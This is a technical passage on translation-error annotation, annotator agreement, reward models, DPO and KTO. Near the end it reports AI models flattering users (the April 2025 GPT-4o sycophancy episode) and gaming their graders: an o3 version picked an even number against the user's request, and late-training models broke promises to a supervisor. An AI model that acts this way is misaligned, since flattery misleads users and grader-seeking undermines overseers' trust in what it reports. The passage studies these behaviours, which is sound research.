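*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter procedure, ESA. Annotators mark error spans as major or minor but don't classify them by type, and they use a special tag for omissions. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with all the marks in view.

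In Kocmi and colleagues' test on English-German translations, the average of the annotators' median times per segment was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. When all annotators' times were pooled, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds. MQM experts also earned twice the hourly wage of ESA annotators, so an ESA segment cost about a third as much as an MQM segment.

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) reports 58 seconds per segment, presumably a mean, for what appear to be the same ESA annotations. If so, the choice of average changes the figure by a factor of two, which is more than the difference between MQM and ESA.

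In the same paper, the time spent on a segment in ESA correlated at 0.19 with the number of words and only 0.04 with the number of marks. For MQM the correlations were 0.30 and 0.06. All four are weak, but length predicts time better than the number of errors does. The researchers also had GPT-4 mark likely errors in advance for annotators to check and edit. The finished annotations contained more than three times as many marks, but the time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The annotators still had to read the translation and decide whether the marks were right.

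Annotating several translations of the same text together can save some of the reading. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) showed professional translators one to four Japanese translations of an English document on one screen. The average time per translated segment was 77.8 seconds with one translation, 55.4 with two, 53.7 with three and 59.3 with four. If the only saving came from reading the English once, the first two figures would imply about 45 seconds for the shared work and 33 for each translation. The average would then fall to 48 seconds with three translations and 44 with four. The measured times were longer, perhaps because it is hard to keep so many versions in mind.

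The time spent judging varies most. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) hired 13 professional translators to mark errors in English-Russian translations without time pressure, using ten error categories and five severity levels. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment. A second group, who had strong English but didn't need translation experience, used ESA and took 2.5 minutes. The researchers compare both times with the 34 seconds for standard ESA in the English-German study.

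The slower annotators found far more errors. The professionals marked 4.66 errors per segment and the second group 3.34, while annotators in the official evaluation of these translations had marked 0.65. That works out to roughly 80, 45 and 50 seconds per error, so the professionals spent eleven times as long per segment as the official annotators but less than twice as long per error. Different people used different procedures, so skill, pay and instructions may all have contributed. The figures cast some doubt on the 10 seconds per sentence in the 2020 study, where annotators may have been fast partly because they overlooked errors.

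### Do annotators mark the same errors?

Suppose two annotators check the German translation of "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population", and one marks "starb" while the other marks "starb 63 Prozent". Both have noticed the same wrong verb, but they disagree completely if the boundaries must match exactly. Researchers often measure overlap with an F1 score, which is twice the number of characters that both marked, divided by the total of their two character counts. Here the score is $2 \times 5/(5+16) \approx 0.48$. If any shared character counts as a match, the annotators agree perfectly. They also agree that the sentence contains an error.

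Agreement figures depend heavily on the unit being compared. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found character-level F1 scores of only 0.31 to 0.35 between professional translators who had marked the same news texts independently. Their F1 gives half credit when two people mark the same character but disagree on severity. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) report 0.43 for MQM marks from the same evaluation campaign, using a different formula and more kinds of text. The figure rises to 0.51 when any overlap counts. Agreement was better on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33).

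Wu and colleagues had two workers mark each of 300 answers. The workers agreed poorly on the exact boundaries of the marked text, but they agreed in 83% of cases on whether a clause-sized piece of text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85% on whether the answer was missing information.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Almost half of the clause-sized pieces in the training data contained an error of the first kind, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Alpha corrects for this, which turns 83% agreement into roughly 0.66. Annotators judged 75% of the answers incomplete, so chance agreement is higher for incompleteness, and 85% becomes only 0.60. Both values are decent, though less impressive than the percentages.

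Larger units don't always improve agreement. On long MQM segments, which could run to several paragraphs, Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of only 0.10 for identifying translations without errors. In that much text, one annotator or the other nearly always finds something minor to mark. A sentence seems a good compromise, since it is long enough that differences over where an error starts and ends matter less, but short enough to be free of errors fairly often.

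*Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* reports the Heidelberg group's best agreement on single words. Three professional translators marked the same 43 sentences from software documentation, and their token-level alpha was 0.466. They agreed less on how bad each sentence was, with an alpha of 0.306 for the share of words marked per sentence, the measure used in the 2020 study.

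One reason is that people set different thresholds. In this trial, one translator marked 25% of the words and the other two 17%. The researchers then reviewed the markings with them. In the main annotation, on different sentences, two of the translators marked about 10% and the third 19%. All three were told to mark only words they would edit or delete, but that choice evidently depends partly on taste.

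Wu and colleagues say their workers agreed more on each type of error than on preferences. CH-Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Their four annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa is a chance-corrected measure much like alpha), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. The instructions probably account for most of this difference. Wu and colleagues asked for every error of a few defined kinds, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues asked people what they liked and disliked. Clear criteria also help annotators agree on preferences. The annotators for *LFQA-E* had to pass a test first, judged only which answer was more complete and informative, and reached a kappa of about 0.65.

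### Missing marks and real disagreement

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that low agreement on spans doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark everything, and one annotator might well agree with another's highlight if shown it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by showing annotators each other's highlights.

Riley and colleagues did something similar with translation errors. A professional annotator received a translation with another annotator's MQM marks and could keep, change or delete them and add new ones. For Chinese-English, reviewers kept 62% of the marks unchanged, altered 13% and deleted 25%. For English-German, the shares were 67%, 12% and 21%. Reviewers also added more than half as many new marks as they had been given. Most marks made by only one annotator seem to be for errors that the other missed or didn't bother to mark.

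Even the deletions only partly reflect disagreement between people. When annotators reviewed their own earlier marks, they deleted 10 to 11% of them and added 30 to 41%. A second reader's deletion rate was therefore only 11 to 14 percentage points higher than the annotators' own.

However, some reviewers accept whatever marks are already there. Riley and colleagues planted false marks on stretches of text that none of three annotators had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-English and 25% in English-German, and one reviewer left 79%. Counting deletions therefore probably understates the true rate of disagreement somewhat.

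Popov and colleagues' comparison also suggests that annotators miss a lot. The slow professionals marked 90% of what the official annotators had marked, but the official annotators marked only 21% of what the professionals did. The 90% is inflated because segments in which the official annotators marked nothing count as fully covered. This affects the 21% less, since the professionals marked errors in most segments.

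If training treats unmarked words as correct, an annotator who skips an error out of haste has the same effect as one who thinks the word is fine.

### What random mistakes cost

Let $s$ be +1 for a correct word and −1 for a wrong one, and suppose an annotator gets each label wrong with probability $e$, independently of everything else. The expected value of the recorded label $\tilde{s}$ is then

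$$E[\tilde{s}] = (1-e)\,s + e\,(-s) = (1-2e)\,s$$

If a fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped, the average update to the model keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2e$. It falls to 80% of its original size when 10% of labels are flipped, to half at 25%, and to zero at 50%.

The random variation does not shrink along with it. Flipping a label reverses the push from a word but leaves its size unchanged, so individual examples vary about as much as before. If the average push from clean labels is $\mu$ and a single example varies around it by $\sigma$, the ratio of signal to noise after $n$ examples is

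$$\frac{(1-2e)\,\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{(1-2e)\,\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

To get back the ratio that $n$ clean examples would give, training needs

$$n' = \frac{n}{(1-2e)^2}$$

That is 1.56 times as many examples when 10% of the labels are wrong, 4 times as many at 25%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The derivation assumes that examples vary a lot even with perfect labels, which is normal in language because the same word appears in very different sentences.

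Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of $e$. Two annotators who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. If the two labels are equally common, chance agreement is one half, and

$$\kappa = \frac{(1-e)^2 + e^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = (1-2e)^2$$

The number of examples therefore grows by a factor of $1/\kappa$. A kappa of 0.47, the value for CH-Wang and colleagues' preferences, corresponds to about 16% wrong labels and 2.1 times as many examples. The token-level alpha of 0.466 gives a similar factor, provided the translators marked about as many words as were really wrong. A method with moderate agreement still saves time overall if it makes annotation more than twice as fast.

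In practice, however, annotators overlook errors more often than they mark correct words as wrong. Suppose they miss a share $m$ of the wrong words and falsely mark a share $f$ of the correct ones. With labels of +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, the average label is $1-2f$ for correct words and $-(1-2m)$ for wrong ones. The difference between these averages is $2(1-m-f)$, compared with 2 for perfect labels.

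If annotators miss half of the errors, the average label of a wrong word is zero, so rewards and penalties cancel. If they miss more than half, training reinforces errors on average, though less strongly than correct words. If the professionals' marks are taken as the truth, the official annotators in Popov and colleagues' comparison missed 79% of the errors, so their labels would average +0.58 on words that a careful translator considers wrong. This is less alarming because many of those errors were slight. Giving unmarked words a smaller reward, or none, would limit the damage.

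### Mistakes that annotators share

More data only helps against mistakes that differ from one annotation to the next. Suppose each of $n$ annotations of the same kind of phrase equals the truth plus a shared bias $b$ plus an individual error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term vanishes as $n$ grows, but the first remains. In the 2020 study, for example, nobody could tell from a single sentence whether the speaker was a woman, so a hundred annotators would all have accepted the masculine German noun.

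Instructions can create such a bias. The ESA scale measures how much of the meaning survives, and Popov and colleagues argue that this favours accuracy over natural wording. When their professionals scored fluency and accuracy separately, a human translation ranked first of eight for fluency but third for accuracy. A model trained on marks that mostly concern meaning could learn to write accurate but stilted Russian, even if many people did the marking.

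Annotators can agree because they share a bias, and agreement alone cannot reveal it. When GPT-4 marked errors in advance, the correlation between scores computed from different annotators' marks rose from 0.33 to 0.67. The researchers attribute this to the annotators all starting from the same pre-filled marks. Agreement on the scores they gave by hand also rose, from 0.38 to 0.53. That could be because annotators paid better attention to real errors, or because GPT-4's marks influenced their view of the translation.

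Almaghout and colleagues tested four language models as annotators. About 60% of the translations that were supposed to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions said to score a translation in the wrong variety as zero. Human annotators did so, with an alpha above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but consistently gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right. Averaging the four models' scores would have produced a stable but wrong score.

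## Learning from ratings and preferences

Training can use ratings and preferences to make whole outputs more or less probable, even though these judgments don't show where the errors are.

### Training on scores

The basic method for training on scores is the policy gradient. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training.) The aim is to maximise the average reward of the model's outputs, where $r(y)$ is the score of output $y$:

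$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible outputs. But since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient, which is the direction in which the parameters should change, is an average over the model's own outputs:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A few samples therefore give an estimate of it. Each round of training has four steps:

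1. The model generates one or more outputs at random, following its own probabilities.
2. A person or a program scores each output.
3. Training subtracts a baseline $b$ from each score, often the average of earlier scores.
4. An output with a positive remainder becomes more probable and one with a negative remainder less so, in proportion to the remainder.

In the weighted likelihood formula, every token of the output gets the weight $r(y) - b$. Suppose a model has only three ways to translate the Hazara sentence, and a rater scores them from 1 to 5:

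| Translation | Probability | Rating | Rating minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara | 0.5 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Er tötete 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara | 0.3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Er tötete 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung der Hazara | 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 |

The baseline is the average rating, 3.2. Without it, all three weights would be positive, so training would reinforce the first translation whenever the model produced it. The better translations would still end up more likely in the long run, because training reinforces them more strongly. The baseline doesn't change the average update, since $\sum_y p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla \sum_y p = \nabla 1 = 0$, but it reduces how often training takes a step in the wrong direction.

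### Reward models

Policy gradient training needs a score for every new sample, and people cannot provide nearly that many scores. Developers therefore train a reward model $\hat r$ on a limited number of human judgements and use it to score the samples.

With ratings, this is ordinary regression. The reward model learns to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the human rating $r_i$:

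$$L_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \hat r(x_i, y_i)\right)^2$$

Preferences contain no number to predict. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which assumes that every output has a hidden reward and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people choose one output over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\hat r(x, y_1) - \hat r(x, y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

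Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 to 88%. The reward model learns by maximising the probability of the choices that people made, where $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the other:

$$L_{\text{preference}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\right)$$

This formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one question leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Bradley-Terry rewards can show which of two answers is better but not whether either is good.

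The model also assumes a single reward for all annotators. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that their preferences vary and that one reward cannot always represent them faithfully. If half the annotators always choose the short answer and the other half always choose the long one, Bradley-Terry gives both answers the same reward, although no annotator is indifferent.

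A reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those people judged. To keep the language model close to them, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

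### Ratings and preferences on 800 translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared ratings with pairwise preferences on the same translations. It used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 compared them in pairs, with the option of stating no preference. The raters saw some items twice, which let the researchers measure self-consistency.

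| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Ratings, standardised | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most consistent raters | – | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

Standardising subtracts each rater's average and divides by that rater's standard deviation, which removes the difference between strict and lenient raters. Preferences have no equivalent correction. Individual raters were more consistent when comparing pairs, but with so few raters the difference was not significant. Raters found comparing pairs only slightly easier than rating single translations (5.7 against 4.8, where 10 meant very easy). Those who rated single translations had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared pairs struggled when the two translations were similar or similarly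 bad.

An alpha of 0.28 is low, but the reward model learned from ratings averaged over raters. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of about

$$\frac{k\,\alpha}{1+(k-1)\,\alpha}$$

When 16 raters all score the same translation, this is 0.86, so the training labels may have been quite good even though any two raters disagreed a lot.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then trained a general translation model with the policy gradient. They drew five translations of each sentence and subtracted a running average of the rewards from each reward. The table shows BLEU scores on other talks.

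| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings of the 800 translations, without a reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Unlimited simulated reward, computed from references | 32.5 |

The rating-based reward model did better than the preference-based one. Its scores also correlated more closely with TER on new translations (0.22 compared with 0.13), though both correlations are weak. The difference may reflect the amount of feedback more than how well people rate or compare translations. The 800 ratings carried up to 2.3 bits each, while the 400 comparisons had three possible answers and so carried at most 1.6 bits each.

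The 1.1-point gain also did not come from the 800 translations alone. To prevent overfitting, the researchers mixed in 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which supplied about four fifths of the reward model's training batches. The main results don't include a reward model trained only on the automatic scores, so it is unclear how much the human ratings added. Reward models fitted to simulated judgements of the same 800 translations did about as well (28.2 and 27.8 BLEU), which suggests that noise in the human judgements was not the main obstacle. The much higher score of 32.5 came from scoring every new sample against a reference, which is possible only where references exist.

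### The shop where ratings did not help

A much larger set of ratings had not improved the translation model it was used to train. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. Training on these ratings as rewards lowered the model's BLEU score slightly, from 28.38 to 28.19. Training on randomly shuffled ratings also gave 28.19.

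Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). Customers gave one title for bean seeds a single star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Nobody had told the customers what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase. Half of the titles had five stars, so the ratings rarely distinguished between titles. Each title also had only about two ratings, too few for individual quirks to average out. But the annotators barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12), so product titles, which are mostly strings of keywords, seem hard for anyone to rate.

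Training on the shop's logged translations as if they were references raised BLEU to 34.5. Restricting the data to titles with five stars gave 34.4, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.2. Most of the benefit came from training on the right kind of text and very little from the human judgements, as in the 2020 study, where a model improved by training on its own translations of talks.

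Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues had more success with feedback that customers gave unintentionally. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. Someone who typed "candado" (padlock) presumably wanted to read that word and not "cerradura", another word for a lock. Compared with plain training on the same translations, this lowered TER from 47.9 to 46.9 and raised the share of search words that appeared in the titles from 63% to 68%. BLEU hardly changed. The clicks were a cleaner signal than the stars, since customers had a reason to click on the right thing, but they also let the researchers reward individual words, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

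### Direct preference optimization

A reward model adds a second model to train, and policy gradient training has to keep generating new text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that preferences can train the language model without either. Their method, DPO, starts from the penalised objective above, whose best solution has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

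The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would require going through every possible output. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two outputs:

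$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other. Both changes are weighted by $\beta$ times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering of the pair, so pairs it already orders correctly count for less. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

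At the start of training, the model equals its reference and both ratios are 1, so it gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the preferred answer's chance to 90% requires the two log-ratios to differ by $\ln 9 / 0.1 \approx 22$. Spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each, this is a change of about 6% in the probability of each token. DPO can thus fit a preference through many small changes that are unrelated to the reason for the preference.

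How precisely a preference locates an error depends on how much the two outputs differ. If the outputs are "Er tötete 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara" and the same sentence with "starb" in place of "tötete", the positive and negative weights on "Er" cancel exactly. The weights on the words after the verb should largely cancel too, so most of what remains falls on the verbs. A preference between two outputs that differ in one place is therefore nearly as precise as an error marking, and it also supplies the replacement. But two answers to an open question usually differ almost everywhere, so a preference between them is much less precise.

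Like the Bradley-Terry model, DPO assumes a single hidden reward. It also works best if the reference model could plausibly have written both outputs. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs. Because the loss depends only on a difference between the two outputs, it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue.

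### Learning from a thumbs-up

Products rarely ask users to compare two answers, but many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived a loss for such single labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO measures how much more probable an output has become, $r_\theta = \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$, and compares this with a reference point $z_0$:

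$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma\left(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\right)\right] & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma\left(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\right)\right] & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, which is the average of $r_\theta$ over the model's own outputs. It plays a similar role to the baseline in a policy gradient. An approved output has to gain more than the model's outputs gain on average, so making everything of a certain kind more probable achieves little. KTO roughly estimates $z_0$ by pairing each input in a batch with an output that belongs to another input.

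The factors $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. When there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. In one experiment they discarded 90% of the good examples, and their model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

Extreme cases also have little influence in KTO, because the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the number inside $\sigma$. This factor is 0.25 at $z = 0$ but below 0.007 at $z = \pm 5$. An approved output that the model has made far less probable therefore has almost no effect on training. This is useful if somebody approved it by mistake, but harmful if the output is correct and hard to learn.

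KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary or noisy feedback, and expect DPO to do better on preferences with little noise and few contradictions.

These labels came from preference datasets, not from buttons in a product. The researchers counted each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad, which they call naive, since the better of two answers can still be poor. The experiments show that a model can learn from single labels, but not that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are as informative as the judgements of paid annotators, and the eBay ratings are a reason to doubt that they are. KTO could also be applied to marked spans instead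 of whole outputs.

### Why preferences became the standard

Ratings did slightly better than preferences in the 2018 translation study, but Lambert says the common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as additional information. The usual justification is that people find comparisons easier and make them more reliably. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a reward model fitted to absolute scores performs worse when different experts score similar outputs inconsistently. Standardising each person's scores solves part of this problem, but it requires enough ratings from each person to estimate their average.

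Preferences can also distinguish between answers that get the same score on a coarse scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 and then compared them. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. This probably matters more as models improve and most answers deserve a 4 or a 5. DPO gave developers another reason to collect pairs by making them simple to use.

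Preferences do not necessarily make better reward models than ratings. Wang and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts and answers, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the model has to score the better answer higher.

| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
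| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strong preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

Chance alone can produce differences of half a point on a test of this size, so ratings and weighted preferences were about equally good, and preferences without their strength were somewhat worse. An extrapolation step raised the combined model to 94.1. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two ratings, so both kinds of annotation captured much the same opinion. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also found that reward models trained as ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry ones, though it used an existing reward model instead of people to judge which responses were better.

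Annotator agreement doesn't clearly favour either ratings or preferences. The chance-corrected agreement on raw preferences was a moderate 0.49. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropping pairs on which annotators differed widely or had no overall preference. This exceeds the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, but removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement.

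Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a more fundamental objection. They prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always choose the better model. Suppose model A corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on two others, so B wins two comparisons out of three. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, A is far better. If the correction is worth only 0.1, B is better, even though the comparisons are the same.

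The proof matters only if the developer has to choose which prompts the model answers well, because a model that could give the best answer to every prompt would need no information about how much each one matters. Real training does seem to involve trade-offs, though. In one DPO run, the loss fell overall but ended higher than it started for 27% of the prompts. The Bradley-Terry model cannot infer how much a prompt matters from how often people choose an answer, because nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous advice.

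Five annotators stated how much they would pay for the better answer in over 25,000 comparisons. They reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This comparison favors the method because only the first model had learned to predict amounts of money, but the method also scored higher on preference-based benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

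Language models now make many of these judgements, and their comparisons may be less reliable than their ratings. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that appealing but irrelevant features swayed language models more easily when the models compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. This may or may not be true of people.

### When a model learns to win approval

A good rating for a whole output rewards everything that led to that output. If a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that is both correct and flattering, training reinforces the flattery too. This contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

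According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user approval adds 0.5. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward and the primary signal the rest, flattery lowers the total by 0.14 points. At 50%, flattery raises the total by 0.10 points, so training encourages it. The real weights are not public, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

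The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, and their thumbs, their preferences between answers and how they used the product showed that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' feedback. More users would not have helped, since many of them shared a bias towards agreeable answers. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

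A capable model might also learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, answered 4.

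Such behaviour is hard to measure because a model that tries to help and one that tries to get a good grade act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

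The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models again sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

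Højmark and colleagues also found the tendency in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On one choice of coding style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points. The gap was 86 points in a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Similar training changed another model, Kimi K2.5, far less.

All of these tests concern coding or honesty, so they don't show how strong the tendency is elsewhere. The graders were automated, unlike the users who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up for agreeing with them, and the study didn't compare rewards for whole outputs with rewards for individual words. Error markings would make it harder to earn credit for a correct answer that includes flattery, if annotators mark the flattery. But a model could learn what a particular annotator tends to mark and avoid only that.

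## What it is worth to know where an error is

A rating rewards or penalises every word of an output equally, so a model learns more slowly from ratings than from error markings. A short calculation shows how much more slowly in the simplest case, though the difference is usually smaller in practice.

### The noise in a single score

Suppose an output has $T$ tokens, and token $t$ deserves a score $s_t$. Assume that the scores are independent of each other, have an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and add up to the output's score $R$. Let $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the change in the parameters that makes token $t$ more probable. With token scores, the policy gradient for this token is $g_t s_t$. With only the total, it is

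$$g_t R = g_t s_t + g_t \sum_{k \neq t} s_k$$

The last term is zero on average, because the other scores have nothing to do with token $t$. Both versions therefore push the model in the same direction on average. But the variances of independent scores add up, so $R$ has a variance of $T\sigma^2$. If the size of $g_t$ doesn't depend on the scores, the average squared size of the update is

$$E\left[\|g_t\|^2 s_t^2\right] = \sigma^2\, E\|g_t\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\left[\|g_t\|^2 R^2\right] = T\sigma^2\, E\|g_t\|^2$$

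The variance is this quantity minus the squared average update, which is small compared with the noise in a single example. With a single total, each token's gradient therefore has about $T$ times the variance.

For a 20-token sentence, the variance is 20 times as large and the standard deviation 4.5 times as large. For a 500-token answer, the factors are 500 and 22. Averaging over $n$ outputs divides the variance by $n$, so training would need 20 or 500 times as many outputs to get an equally precise gradient.

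If each word is equally likely to be right, scoring +1, or wrong, scoring −1, this noise gives a correct word in a 20-word sentence a negative total 32% of the time. In a 500-word answer, the figure is 46%, so training pushes the correct word down almost as often as up.

In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times and gave each answer a single score. The squared distance between an answer's gradient and the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. This confirms that long answers give noisier updates, but the experiment had no token scores for comparison, so it doesn't test the factor of $T$.

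### Where the assumptions fail

Errors often depend on each other, which can make a single score more or less useful. A difficult source sentence makes many words go wrong together. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the total of 20 scores has a variance of $58\sigma^2$ instead of $20\sigma^2$. Translating the same sentence several times during training and subtracting the average score can remove much of this extra variance, because the sentence's difficulty affects all the translations.

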